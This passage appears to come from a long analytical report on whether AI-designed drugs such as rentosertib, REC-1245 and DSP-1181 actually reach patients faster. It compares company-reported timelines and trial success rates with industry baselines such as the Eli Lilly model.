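Every duration in the table comes from the company that ran the programme or from its employees, including those reported by a news outlet. Only rentosertib's is taken from a scientific paper, which gives the 18 months in a single statement without a dated list of steps. In their abstract, Ren and colleagues give 18 months for "this work" just after describing two Phase I trials, but that time covers only the path from target to candidate, before either trial.

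The drug DSP-1181 became the standard example of AI's speed. When it entered its first trial on 30 January 2020, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia reported in *New Drug Candidate Created Using AI begins Clinical Trial* (2020) that its "exploratory research phase" had taken under 12 months, against an average of 4.5 years. They took this average from Paul and colleagues' model, so it leaves out the animal safety studies. Press coverage widened the claim, and pharmaphorum reported that "the entire project" took 12 months instead of the usual five years.

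The companies gave no start date for DSP-1181, so outsiders can't tell when the 12 months began. Their partnership dates from November 2014, according to BioCentury's *ex scientia, Sumitomo Dainippon deal* (2015), and the first trial of the drug, which Sumitomo later dropped, began 62 months later. The compound that Exscientia delivered in 2015 activated two receptors, whereas the 2020 announcement describes DSP-1181 as acting on one, so they are probably different compounds. If work on DSP-1181 began soon after the deal, the drug took nearly as long to reach a volunteer as a drug in the Eli Lilly model, but if work began in 2018, it took far less time.

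EXS4318 is a better test of design software than DSP-1181 because, according to Exscientia, several large companies had tried and failed to make a sufficiently potent and selective compound for its target. The US company Bristol Myers Squibb licensed the compound and announced the start of a Phase I trial in February 2023.

Insilico's 22 programmes are the largest set. Fierce Biotech describes the average of 13 months as the time to narrow a list of possible molecules down to one, which may leave out the choice of target. In a later announcement, Insilico Medicine gives "roughly 12 to 18 months" to reach a candidate. Scientific Computing World quotes the biologist Rachel DeVay Jacobson, who gives 12 to 18 months as the time from discovery to the start of safety studies. These figures could describe the same projects with slightly different start and end points. The speedup against the Eli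 Lilly model is 4.2 if the typical time is 13 months and 3.0 if it is 18.

All 22 programmes reached a candidate, so the average leaves out any that Insilico abandoned before that point. In the Eli Lilly model, about half of programmes fail between the choice of target and the candidate. Insilico's records would show whether a smaller share of its programmes fail.

### Animal safety studies and permission to start

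Before giving a new compound to people, a company has to test its toxicity in animals and make enough of it to a controlled standard. Companies call this work IND-enabling, after the investigational new drug (IND) application that they submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company may start the trial if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Some companies use software to drop compounds that look toxic before animal studies, but software cannot shorten a four-week dosing study.

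Fierce Biotech reports that, by Insilico's count, all its candidates advanced to the safety studies except those it chose to drop for strategic reasons. Outsiders can't tell how promising the dropped ones were. Ten candidates had permission for human trials. Insilico later reported 31 candidates and "over 10" permissions, so candidates may be accumulating faster than trials can start. Newer candidates have also had less time to get through the safety studies, and Insilico may have sold or licensed others.

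**Rentosertib.** Fierce Biotech dates Insilico's announcement of the candidate to February 2021, with the first human trials planned for later that year. Counting back 18 months puts the discovery of the target at about August 2019. The usually quoted time from target discovery to first human dose is 30 months, which would end in about February 2022. Scientific Computing World mentions Insilico's "30-month sprint" without saying where it starts or stops, but the trial records fit this timeline. The Australian registration number for the first human study and the New Zealand ethics committee's reference for the Phase I trial both date from 2021. On these dates, the safety studies and permission took a year at most.

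The 30-month figure also depends on what counts as a first dose. In the Australian study, healthy volunteers received 100 micrograms by injection, a microdose meant to show how the body handles the drug. The Phase I trial in New Zealand then gave healthy volunteers 10 to 120 milligrams by mouth. A company that counts a microdose as the first dose can report a shorter time than one that goes straight to Phase I.

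**REC-1245.** Recursion's 18 months ended when the safety studies began. Recursion (2024) announced the FDA's permission on 2 October 2024, and the first patient had received the drug by 3 December. Counting from the finding about RBM39 in 2021, the drug took 35 to 47 months to reach a patient, at least 17 of them after the 18 months Recursion reported. Recursion used some of that time to search patient data for markers of who might respond, which could make the later trials more informative. It also had to find patients with advanced cancer whom standard treatment had failed or who couldn't tolerate it, which is harder than recruiting healthy volunteers, although here it took only two months from the FDA's permission.

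**REC-4539.** This drug against the cancer target LSD1 has the longest recorded wait before a first human dose. Recursion (2026) announced on 6 May 2026 that a first patient had received it, and the company dates the dose to April. REC-4539 is probably the compound that Exscientia (2023) called EXS74539 and described in March 2023 as already in safety studies. The number, the target and the two main properties match, and Recursion took over Exscientia in between. If so, the drug waited 37 months from that point, nearly twice the 20 months it took to design. Lack of money, other drugs taking priority or the takeover may have caused some of the delay, so the wait is an upper limit on how long the safety work needed.

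### The whole stretch to the first human dose

| Programme | To the candidate or start of safety studies | From there to the first human dose | Total | Speedup against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly model | 54 months | 12 months | 66 months | 1 |
| Rentosertib | 18 months | up to 12 months | up to 30 months | at least 2.2 |
| REC-1245 | under 18 months | at least 17 months | 35–47 months | 1.4–1.9 |
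| REC-4539, if it is EXS74539 | 20 months | at least 37 months | at least 57 months | at most 1.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the dates above, and three drugs are too few for an average. The comparison slightly understates the speed of rentosertib and REC-1245, because their totals include the discovery of the target and the model's 66 months do not. It also overstates their speed, because companies publicise their successes and because the Eli Lilly figures come from older and perhaps different kinds of projects.

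Even so, the pattern fits the speedup formula. The companies cut the design stage to about a third of its former length, but the total fell by less because the next stage shows no clear gain. That stage took up to a year for rentosertib and at least 17 months for the other two drugs. It makes up less than a fifth of the time to the first human dose in the model, but roughly half or more for REC-1245 and about two-thirds for REC-4539. Shortening the safety studies and the waiting around them would now save more time than faster design.

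BCG's estimates for Wellcome are more modest than the companies' headline claims. BCG extrapolated from public data on early AI programmes and estimated savings in time and cost of 25% to 50% or more from discovery up to the preclinical stage. Saving 25% to 50% of the 66 months gives a speedup of 1.3 to 2, close to those in the dated cases. Over the full 13.5 years to launch, the same number of months saved would give a speedup of only 1.1 to 1.3. Peter Coveney, who directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London, similarly told Scientific Computing World that AI might in some cases cut the overall timeline from ten years to nine.

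## AI drug programmes from first human dose to approval

*AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by the vendor IntuitionLabs, reports that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. Nobody can yet time such a programme from target to approval, but this is almost possible for rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug. Its early trials have exact dates, Phase III began in September 2026, and Insilico has given a schedule for the rest.

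### Rentosertib's trials so far

Insilico Medicine (2021) announced the first human microdose on 30 November 2021, 27 months after its software picked the target in August 2019. The 30 months that Insilico usually quotes run to the start of the Phase I trial in New Zealand on 21 February 2022. A heading in Insilico's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug Discovered and Designed* applies the figure to the trial's success, "Phase 1 Clinical Success in Less than 30 Months", but the trial finished in month 40.

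That trial took just over nine months, although no volunteer took the drug for more than about ten days. The registry entry, *A Phase 1, Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055* (2021), lists 78 healthy volunteers in groups that started one after another. Investigators in such trials check that each dose is safe before giving the next group a higher one, so the length depends more on the number of dose levels than on the number of people. Ren and colleagues report a further Phase I trial in China, which found that the body handled the drug similarly.

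Phase IIa, the first trial in patients with IPF, began in China on 19 June 2023, according to its registry entry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that doctors at 22 hospitals randomly assigned 71 patients to 12 weeks of placebo or of INS018_055 at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. The last patient finished in August 2024, and Insilico Medicine (2024) announced the first results on 12 November.

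The trial mainly tested safety, but investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. IPF patients normally lose capacity over time, and existing drugs only slow the loss. Capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 on placebo.

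The gap between the groups is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the two published intervals gives an interval of about −10 to 250 mL for the gap, so chance could still explain it. Individual readings were also noisy. Two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, five times the gap between the groups. Insilico also reports that the effect grew with the dose, but two of the three regimens gave the same total of 60 mg a day. The evidence justifies a larger trial but does not show that the drug works.

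*New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose team led the trial, lists diarrhoea and abnormal liver function as the most common side effects, each in 14.8% of patients. All side effects went away when patients stopped taking the drug.

Phase III will test the drug at 47 centres in China. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026 and expects to enrol 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly rate of decline in their lung capacity. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval "under favorable conditions".

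### Adding up the years

Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reports Insilico's own schedule. The company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have first results by December 2029, apply for approval by March 2030 and receive it by September 2030. Approval would then come four years after the first dose, at the upper end of Xu's range.

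| Stage | Dates | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | Aug 2019 – Feb 2021 | 18 | 14% |
| Animal safety studies, permission and microdose | Feb 2021 – Feb 2022 | 12 | 9% |
| Phase I, New Zealand | Feb 2022 – Dec 2022 | 10 | 8% |
| Between Phase I and Phase IIa | Dec 2022 – Jun 2023 | 6 | 5% |
| Phase IIa, China | Jun 2023 – Aug 2024 | 14 | 11% |
| Between Phase IIa and Phase III | Aug 2024 – Sep 2026 | 25 | 19% |
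| Phase III recruitment (planned) | Sep 2026 – Nov 2028 | 26 | 20% |
| Last patient's treatment, first results (planned) | Nov 2028 – Dec 2029 | 13 | 10% |
| Application and review (planned) | Dec 2029 – Sep 2030 | 9 | 7% |
| Whole path | Aug 2019 – Sep 2030 | 133 | 100% |

The table counts from calendar month to calendar month, and its shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. If Insilico keeps to its plan, rentosertib will take 11 years and one month.

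In the Eli Lilly model, the stages up to the candidate take 54 months, and Insilico took 18. Had Insilico also taken 54, its whole path would have taken 169 months instead of 133, an end-to-end speedup of 1.27. Measured against the model's total of 162 months, the speedup is 1.22. Insilico's own baseline gives a smaller saving. *AI Meets IPF* puts the industry average from project start to candidate at 2.5 to 4 years, which would make the end-to-end speedup 1.1 to 1.2. If approval comes after three years, as in Xu's best case, Insilico's total falls to 121 months and the speedup from the 36 months saved early rises to 1.30.

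From the candidate onwards, rentosertib is no faster than a conventional drug, whatever software contributed to its trials. It needs 115 months from candidate to approval, while the model allows 108 months from candidate to launch. This doesn't show that Insilico runs trials badly, because the average drug in the model is not a lung drug and IPF progresses slowly enough to need long trials.

For 31 of the 133 months, no patient in China was taking part in a trial of the drug because one trial had ended and the next had not begun. These gaps lasted longer than target discovery and molecule design combined. After the Phase IIa results, 22 months passed before the first Phase III dose. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout* said that Insilico intended to discuss a Phase IIb trial with regulators. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* later reported that the company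 would skip that trial and go straight to Phase III in China while preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, which it did on 30 December 2025. Raising money and talking to regulators may account for much of the wait, and better molecule design would not speed up either.

Skipping Phase IIb probably saved a year or more, but Phase III is therefore based on 12 weeks of data from 18 patients at the top dose. In *AI Meets IPF*, Toby Maher, a lung specialist and investigator on one of the trials, points to several late-stage failures of IPF drugs in the last decade. The schedule is for China, and patients elsewhere would wait longer because a combined Phase IIb and III trial for the United States is a separate project.

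### What sets the length of a trial

A trial lasts as long as it takes to find the patients, treat the last one and analyse the results. If a trial needs *n* patients, *m* centres each recruit *r* patients a month, treatment lasts *D* months and analysis takes *A* months, its length is roughly

*L* = *n*/(*m* × *r*) + *D* + *A*

Rentosertib's Phase III trial has 320 patients (*n*), 47 sites (*m*) and a 12-month treatment period (*D*). Insilico's schedule implies that each site recruits 0.26 patients a month (*r*), so recruitment takes 26 months and one month is left between the last patient's final visit and the first results (*A*). That is tight, because the much smaller Phase IIa trial needed about three months for the same step.

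**Recruitment.** This step takes the longest, and its length depends more on the place than on the drug. In China, Phase IIa enrolled its 71 patients within nine months, about eight a month. A parallel trial of the same drug in the United States, also with 12 weeks of treatment, began on 8 February 2024. Its registry entry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, gives a target of 60 patients and an expected end in February 2026. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983*, which tracks whether sponsors report results on time, still listed the trial as ongoing in March 2026. Syfrah's *NCT05975983*, a copy of registry data, shows it past its planned end and still recruiting at 12 sites, with the target cut to 40. If that entry is current, the American trial enrolled fewer than two patients a month, about a fifth of the Chinese rate, a difference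 that the software could not change even though it had designed the molecule in 18 months.

If the 47 Phase III centres each recruited at the Phase IIa rate per hospital, they would finish in 19 months instead of the planned 26. Insilico may have planned for a lower rate because patients are less willing to risk a year on placebo than 12 weeks of it. Adding centres speeds up recruitment until they compete for the same patients.

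AI tools can speed up one part of recruitment. In a 2024 test by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, a language model called TrialGPT, which compares patients' records with a trial's entry criteria, cut the time staff spent on screening by about 43%, a stage speedup of 1.8. This shortens a trial only where staff time limits recruitment, and it can't add patients where few have the disease. Broader claims are often less well measured. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* says AI is "speeding clinical trials", but the only duration it reports is the 12 to 18 months that Insilico takes to reach a candidate, before any trial starts.

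A trial's endpoint is the result used to decide whether the drug works, and it determines how long each patient must stay in the trial. Lung capacity falls slowly in IPF, so a difference between drug and placebo takes time to show. Trials of nerandomilast, a rival IPF drug, also measured the decline at week 52. An earlier sign that reliably predicted the decline over a year would allow a shorter trial. Insilico has found a possible sign in Phase IIa, where blood levels of a protein linked to collagen fell more in patients whose lung capacity improved. If regulators accepted a 12-week endpoint of that kind, the trial would be about nine months shorter. They would first need evidence that the protein predicts the outcome both for drugs that work and for drugs that fail, and collecting it would require other long trials.

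The number of patients a trial needs grows with the noise in the measurement and shrinks with the square of the drug's effect. At the same level of noise, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients. Doubling rentosertib's effect would cut recruitment for its Phase III trial from 26 months to six or seven, saving more time than Insilico spent finding the target and designing the molecule. Making drugs more effective is the strongest way better design could shorten trials, and it is why Amodei's one-year path applies to drugs that work very well. Regulators also want enough patients to reveal uncommon side effects, which limits how small a trial can be.

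**Review.** Insilico allows three months to prepare the application and six for the review. In June 2025 the FDA announced a programme that gives national priority vouchers to selected drugs. It aims to decide on these drugs in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, but a target for selected drugs is weak evidence of how long the average review will take. For rentosertib, cutting a six-month review to two months would shorten the whole path by 3%, and an instant decision would make it only 1.05 times as fast.

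Trials take much longer for some diseases. For cancer, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that the three trial phases average 10.8 years in total, compared with 6.5 in the Eli Lilly model. About half of the trials of AI-discovered drugs are in cancer, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, so these longer timelines apply to much of the field's output.

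### Baricitinib, a fast path with an old drug

Baricitinib was already an approved arthritis pill when COVID-19 appeared. BenevolentAI, a London company, searched for existing drugs that might help, using software that links published biomedical findings, and in February 2020 its researchers proposed baricitinib in a letter to *The Lancet*. They expected it to hinder the virus from entering cells and to reduce lung-damaging inflammation. The US National Institutes of Health began a trial in May, and on 19 November, nine and a half months after the letter, the FDA authorised emergency use of baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir. The FDA fully approved baricitinib for COVID-19 in May 2022, 27 months after the letter.

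Existing safety data saved the most time. Nobody had to design a molecule, repeat the basic animal studies or run a new Phase I trial before treating patients. The trial enrolled more than 1,000 hospital patients in under two months, because the pandemic had filled the wards, and followed each for about four weeks. An emergency authorisation also requires less evidence than an approval.

The AI contributed the idea quickly, but how much time that saved is harder to judge, since doctors were testing other anti-inflammatory drugs at the same time without such software. In June 2020, three months after their trial opened, British researchers reported that dexamethasone, a cheap old steroid, reduced deaths. Repurposing drugs in the pandemic was fast with or without AI. Neither case is much evidence about developing a new molecule for a slowly progressing disease, such as rentosertib.

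### Drugs that stopped

Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma designed DSP-1181 in under 12 months, the best-known time saving in AI drug design, but the compound never got past Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that it had a favourable safety profile and that the reasons for ending such programmes often include competition and business strategy.

Recursion's REC-994, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, got as far as Phase II. Results in September 2024 showed that the drug was safe but gave little evidence that it worked (Rogelberg, 2025, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*). In May 2025 Recursion shelved three drugs to cut costs after its merger with Exscientia. A spokesperson called the decision "data-driven" and a planned outcome of the merger. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists REC-994's weak results as one cause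 of the restructuring. The review also reports that Exscientia ended a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of its type had little effect, and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after a setback to its lead drug.

Most of these failures concern efficacy, which design software can't test. The Exscientia case also shows that a rival's disappointing data can end a programme, even if the company designed its own molecule quickly.

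### Drugs in late trials, and one company yet to start

Besides rentosertib, at least two arguably AI-designed drugs have reached Phase III. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from the American firm Nimbus, is further along than rentosertib. Takeda reported success in two Phase III trials in December 2025 and said that it would apply for approval. Zasocitinib's designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from the American company Generate:Biomedicines, is also in Phase III. Success for either would show that a drug designed largely on a computer can pass the final test, but judging whether the path was shorter requires the dates of each stage.

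Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis leads, is further behind. According to Dubach (2026), it was aiming for its first clinical candidates in late 2026. The company was founded in 2021, so it has spent about five years on work that Hassabis hopes to shorten to months or weeks. Some of that time went into building software that later programmes can reuse, so a fair test of his claim would be how long the company's third or fourth drug takes.

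### Success rates so far

The standard estimate of how often AI drugs succeed in trials comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) at BCG. Meier, Markey and van Langen, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, call it a first analysis of the pipelines of AI-focused companies. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path*, the team screened more than 100 such companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, and in Phase II, 4 of 10.

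The Phase I success rate of 87.5% is well above the historical 40% to 65%. With 24 trials, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, so the gap probably reflects a real difference between these drugs and the average. The Phase II rate of 40% is close to the usual rate, but its interval runs from 12% to 74%, so the true rate could be far below the industry's or about twice as high.

Researchers still disagree about why the Phase I rate is higher. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets the pattern as a success of molecular design, in which software helps predict the safety problems that appear in Phase I but not whether acting on the target helps patients. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an objection from Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes chose well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety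 problems are less likely whoever designs the molecule. DSP-1181, which acted on a receptor of a well-known family, fits their description. Comparing AI compounds with the average for all drugs can't settle the question, but comparing them with conventional compounds for the same targets could.

A higher success rate in Phase I alone is also less valuable than it looks. Drugs that would once have failed there go on to Phase II, and if they fail at the usual rate, they fail later and at greater cost. The additional drugs that pass Phase I lead to more launches only if they are as likely to work as the rest. On that assumption, replacing the Eli Lilly model's success rates for Phase I and Phase II with 87.5% and 40% raises the chance of getting from Phase I to launch from 11.7% to 22%. Given the interval for the Phase II rate alone, that chance could be anywhere between 7% and 41%.

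ProMarket describes BCG's estimate of the net effect as positive but modest, assuming that Phase III success stays at its historical rate. PitchBook, which sells investment data, is more optimistic and forecasts that the overall chance of success might rise from about 8% to 18%, according to BioSpace. This forecast appears to add no new evidence, since PitchBook's success rates are the same as BCG's and it notes that companies built around AI had completed only ten trials. PitchBook also compares the 40% success rate in Phase II with an industry average of 29%, while others put that average near 40%. Much of the apparent gain therefore depends on which average is used.

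The results are also incomplete, since 67 of the 75 compounds were still in trials in 2023, and those with results by then are not a random sample. Companies report many of the outcomes themselves, and a small company whose value depends on one compound has a reason to move it into Phase II when a large company might drop it. If the true Phase II success rate were 40% for AI drugs and 29% for the industry, it would take about 140 completed Phase II programmes to detect the difference reliably, 14 times as many as Jayatunga and colleagues had.

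## Why comparisons with industry averages can mislead

Each speedup given so far for an AI drug programme is an industry average divided by the company's own figure. This ratio measures the effect of AI only if the programmes being compared are otherwise alike, but the AI programmes are newer and come mostly from small companies. Many of them target proteins that chemists already knew how to reach with a drug, and some of the work took place in China, where companies get drugs into trials quickly with or without AI. Insilico's average of 13 months to a preclinical candidate is 4.2 times as fast as the Eli Lilly model, but only 2.3 times as fast as the figure its chief executive gives for Chinese drug companies in general.

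### One drug, four durations

The choice of start and end dates can more than double a drug's reported development time. For example, Pfizer began the search that led to its COVID-19 pill Paxlovid in March 2020, and its chemists first made the active ingredient, nirmatrelvir, on 22 July, as Halford (2023) reports in *How to Scale Up a Lifesaving Molecule in a Matter of Months*.

| Start | End | Months |
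|---|---|---|
| First synthesis, July 2020 | Application for emergency use, November 2021 | 16 |
| First synthesis, July 2020 | Emergency authorisation, December 2021 | 17 |
| Start of the programme, March 2020 | Emergency authorisation, December 2021 | 21 |
| Start of the programme, March 2020 | Full FDA approval, May 2023 | 38 |

Allais, Connor and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months*, count 17 months from the drug's first synthesis to its authorisation. Pfizer's *Charting a New Course for a COVID-19 Treatment* gives 16 months "from initial discovery efforts to regulatory submission". Since Pfizer applied in November 2021, those 16 months must begin with the first synthesis, which leaves out the four months of searching before it. A National Academies slide lists both the four months and the 17 months, and Drug Discovery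 News gives their sum, 21 months, as the time to "FDA approval". But the FDA had only authorised emergency use by then. Full approval followed in May 2023, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The Discovery of PAXLOVID* (2024).

Drug Discovery News compares the 21 months with a typical 10 to 12 years, which would make Paxlovid about six times as fast. The typical figure normally runs to full approval, which Paxlovid took 38 months to reach, making it between three and four times as fast. For patients, who could take the pill from December 2021, 21 months is a fair lead time. But the FDA required less evidence then than it does for full approval, and the 10 to 12 years include the time companies spend collecting the rest.

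### Two and a half, four and a half or six years

Reports on rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, contain a similar mismatch. NVIDIA's *Quicker Cures* states that conventional methods would have taken up to six years and that Insilico reached Phase I in two and a half, "one-third of the time". According to VentureBeat, the six-year figure is Insilico's own estimate. Two and a half years is 42% of six, so the speedup is at most 2.4 times, not 3.

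Other writers then applied the six-year figure to a shorter stretch of work. *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine*, a review, reports that the discovery time for the same drug fell from six years to 18 months, a fourfold speedup. But the 18 months end when Insilico named its candidate, about a year before Phase I. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, a news article, compares the 18 months with "five to six years". In the Eli Lilly model, it takes four and a half years to reach a candidate and five and a half to reach the first human dose.

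Insilico Medicine has more recently given a lower industry average of 2.5 to 4 years from project start to candidate, which it has also worded as "2.5 to 4-plus years". Using a baseline of 2.5 years instead of 4.5 cuts the reported speedup nearly in half.

Two baselines can also have the same length but cover different stages of work. The consultancy McKinsey modelled a company developing an antibody against a target that others have already tested in patients. It estimated that, outside China, the company would take 54 months to go from identifying the target to finishing the studies that regulators require before human trials. Eli Lilly's model also has a 54-month figure, but it only covers the work up to selecting a drug candidate. The required studies add another 12 months, for a total of 66, so McKinsey's newer benchmark is 18% shorter over the same stages.

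### Averages from large companies before 2008

Part of that difference may come from the age of the Lilly model's data, which cover large companies and end in 2007. Conventional chemists have had years since then to improve their methods, and any time they saved appears in the comparison as a gain from AI. McKinsey's benchmark is weak evidence of how much time they saved, because a company pursuing a target that others have already proven has an easier job than the average programme in the Lilly data.

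Company size also matters. Allais and colleagues report that at Pfizer, a project to develop a drug's manufacturing process normally must pass several internal reviews, where managers weigh it against every other drug competing for the same staff and money. Moving one manufacturing step from the laboratory bench to the commercial plant this way typically takes from several quarters to over a year. For nirmatrelvir, Pfizer went ahead without waiting for the reviews, and the same move took 13 weeks.

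A large company's average includes time that projects spend waiting for a decision. A small company with one leading drug may avoid much of that wait, whatever software it uses. Projects can also wait at small companies, as Recursion's REC-4539 may show, so the advantage is probably largest in the first years, when a company has few drugs and plenty of its investors' money.

### Programmes that have not finished

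Insilico's 22 programmes all reached a candidate between 2021 and 2024. The group can include a quick programme that began in 2023 but not a slower one that began in the same month and was still running at the end of 2024. This lowers the average time to a candidate even if the company reports every candidate it names.

In an invented example, a company starts one programme a month for four years. Half of its programmes take 12 months to reach a candidate and half take 36, so the true average is 24 months. At the end of the fourth year, 18 of the quick programmes have finished but only six of the slow ones. The finished programmes average 18 months, a quarter below the true figure.

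In general, if a company starts programmes at a steady rate for *W* months, and the durations have mean *μ* and variance *σ*² and none exceeds *W*, the finished programmes average

*μ* − *σ*²/(*W* − *μ*)

The error depends mostly on how much the durations vary. If nearly all of Insilico's programmes take 12 to 18 months, as one of its announcements suggests, the error is a small fraction of a month. If the error were as large as in the example, 13 months would become about 17, and the speedup against the Lilly model would fall from 4.2 to 3.1. Insilico could settle this by publishing a start date for every programme, including those still running.

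Abandoned programmes distort the durations less, because the Lilly figures also describe programmes that got through each stage.

Publicity adds a further bias. Insilico and Fosun's cancer drug took nine months, the shortest time among the 22 candidates. Rentosertib is a fairer example, since Insilico chose it for its most detailed paper even though it took 18 months, longer than the company's average.

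### Targets that chemists already knew

Some proteins are much easier to design drugs for than others. By early 2022, AI drug companies had disclosed the targets of only about a quarter of their programmes. More than 60% of those targets were enzymes, a class with a long record of successful drugs, and much of the rest were receptors from another well-known family. Large drug companies had a more even mix of old and new target classes, so the average for all drugs partly reflects work on harder targets.

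However, counting targets by class makes them look more familiar than they are, because a target can belong to a familiar class and still have no drug. SHP2, WRN and MALT1 are all enzymes, but the AI-derived compounds were among the first against these targets to enter human trials or the studies that precede trials.

Rentosertib's target, TNIK, was new for lung fibrosis, but Insilico could start from earlier inhibitors and their X-ray structures. Ren and colleagues report that the two inhibitors in those structures bind to the same amino acid, cysteine 108, and Insilico set its design software to propose molecules that would also bind to it. However, rentosertib is predicted to reach deep into a second pocket that the older two leave empty. One of the older inhibitors also strongly inhibits eight unintended enzymes, and inhibiting six of those takes a much higher dose of rentosertib.

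The Lilly model allows a year for finding the first active compounds. If the older inhibitors had saved a conventional team that whole year, the fair baseline for rentosertib would be 42 months to a candidate, and the speedup would be 2.3 instead of 3.0. Subtracting the full year is probably generous, because Insilico's first compounds were new and had their own faults. The unfamiliar part of the project was the biological hypothesis. Such hypotheses take little time to propose, and Phase III will now test this one.

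### The speed of Chinese companies

Insilico is based in Boston but has a large operation in China, and its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, considers China the key to the company's success, according to Hindustan Times' *InSilico is on a mission*. He said big drug companies elsewhere take about four and a half years to get from identifying a novel target to preclinical trials, while Chinese firms take roughly two and a half.

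On those numbers, Chinese companies in general save 24 months compared with big companies elsewhere. Insilico saves 41 on average, so its Chinese competitors share more than half of its advantage. His estimate is a round number, and some of those competitors use AI as well, but only a minority do. Fangning Zhang, who leads McKinsey's life sciences practice in Greater China, counts more than 100 AI drug discovery companies there among thousands of biotechnology firms, and says experts see Chinese AI in this field as still largely catching up.

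McKinsey's antibody model shows a smaller gap over a longer part of drug development. Discovery, including safety studies, takes 36 months in China and 54 elsewhere, a 1.5-fold speedup. Clinical development takes 87 months in China and 100 elsewhere, though in the model the Chinese company also runs its late trials worldwide. Together, these differences bring a launch forward by about two and a half years. The model's Chinese company represents best-in-class performance, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

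The causes that McKinsey lists have little to do with software:

- Chinese regulators now offer a 30-day review of applications to start a trial.
- Contract laboratories and manufacturers work close to each other, with staff ready to start.
- Companies run early steps in parallel, collect less data before each decision and work longer hours.
- Large hospitals concentrate many patients with few other treatment options, so trials enrol two to five times faster.

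BioCentury's *Speed of China's early clinical trials raises bar for Western biotechs* (2025) also identifies recruitment as the biggest factor in early trials. The fivefold gap in enrolment between rentosertib's Chinese and American trials is consistent with this.

Zhang says that the acceleration holds "at least for established mechanisms of action". Chinese companies tend to work on the same few proven targets, where later teams can learn from earlier ones. Part of the Chinese advantage therefore comes from working on familiar targets, so correcting a speedup in full for both the Chinese advantage and target familiarity would overcorrect. Zhavoronkov would answer that Insilico's drugs are more novel than those of its local rivals, which makes its 13 months more impressive compared with their 30.

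A fast trial in China does not always save time elsewhere. BioSpace's *With Chinese Assets in Hand* notes that drugs tested in China still have to be proven in populations closer to that of the United States, and that the American company Summit Therapeutics has struggled to match its drug's results in China.

### Urgency and money

Nirmatrelvir went from an idea to its first human dose in 12 months, while rentosertib, the best-documented AI programme, took 30. A conventional company with enough reason to hurry can therefore be much faster.

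Money explains some of Pfizer's speed. The company paid for each step before it knew whether the last one had worked. It bought starting materials before it had the trial results and lined up five to seven suppliers for each of the three main building blocks, where a normal new drug would have two. Its chemists also made compounds on a scale that AI companies avoid. Halford reports that nirmatrelvir was one of about 20 compounds they made on the same day, while Insilico makes about five a month in an average programme.

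The rest came from older research. Boceprevir, a hepatitis C drug withdrawn from the market in 2015, had used one of the three building blocks, and the method of making that block was still available. A second block was already on sale. Pfizer chemists had described the starting point for the third in 2001, in work on the common cold virus, and used it again in a project against the first SARS virus in 2003. That project never led to a medicine, but it gave Pfizer a chemical fragment that fitted this type of enzyme before COVID-19 existed.

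Allais and colleagues do not think an ordinary programme could proceed at nirmatrelvir's pace, because no company would risk so much money on every drug before knowing whether it works. Nirmatrelvir is therefore a poor baseline for everyday drug development, but its speed does weaken the inference from "faster than average" to "faster because of AI". A young company that has to show results before its funding runs out also has reasons to hurry, and that urgency would shorten its timelines even if its software were no better than anyone else's.

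### What counts as an AI drug

There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, companies apply the label to anything from a drug for which AI helped find the first compound to one for which AI drove the whole discovery cycle.

Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, shows how much can depend on which drugs are counted as AI drugs. Its designers relied on physics-based simulation, and it acts on TYK2, an enzyme whose close relatives already had about ten marketed drugs against them. Unless zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, AI has not yet produced a new molecule that succeeded in Phase III, since rentosertib has only just begun its Phase III trial.

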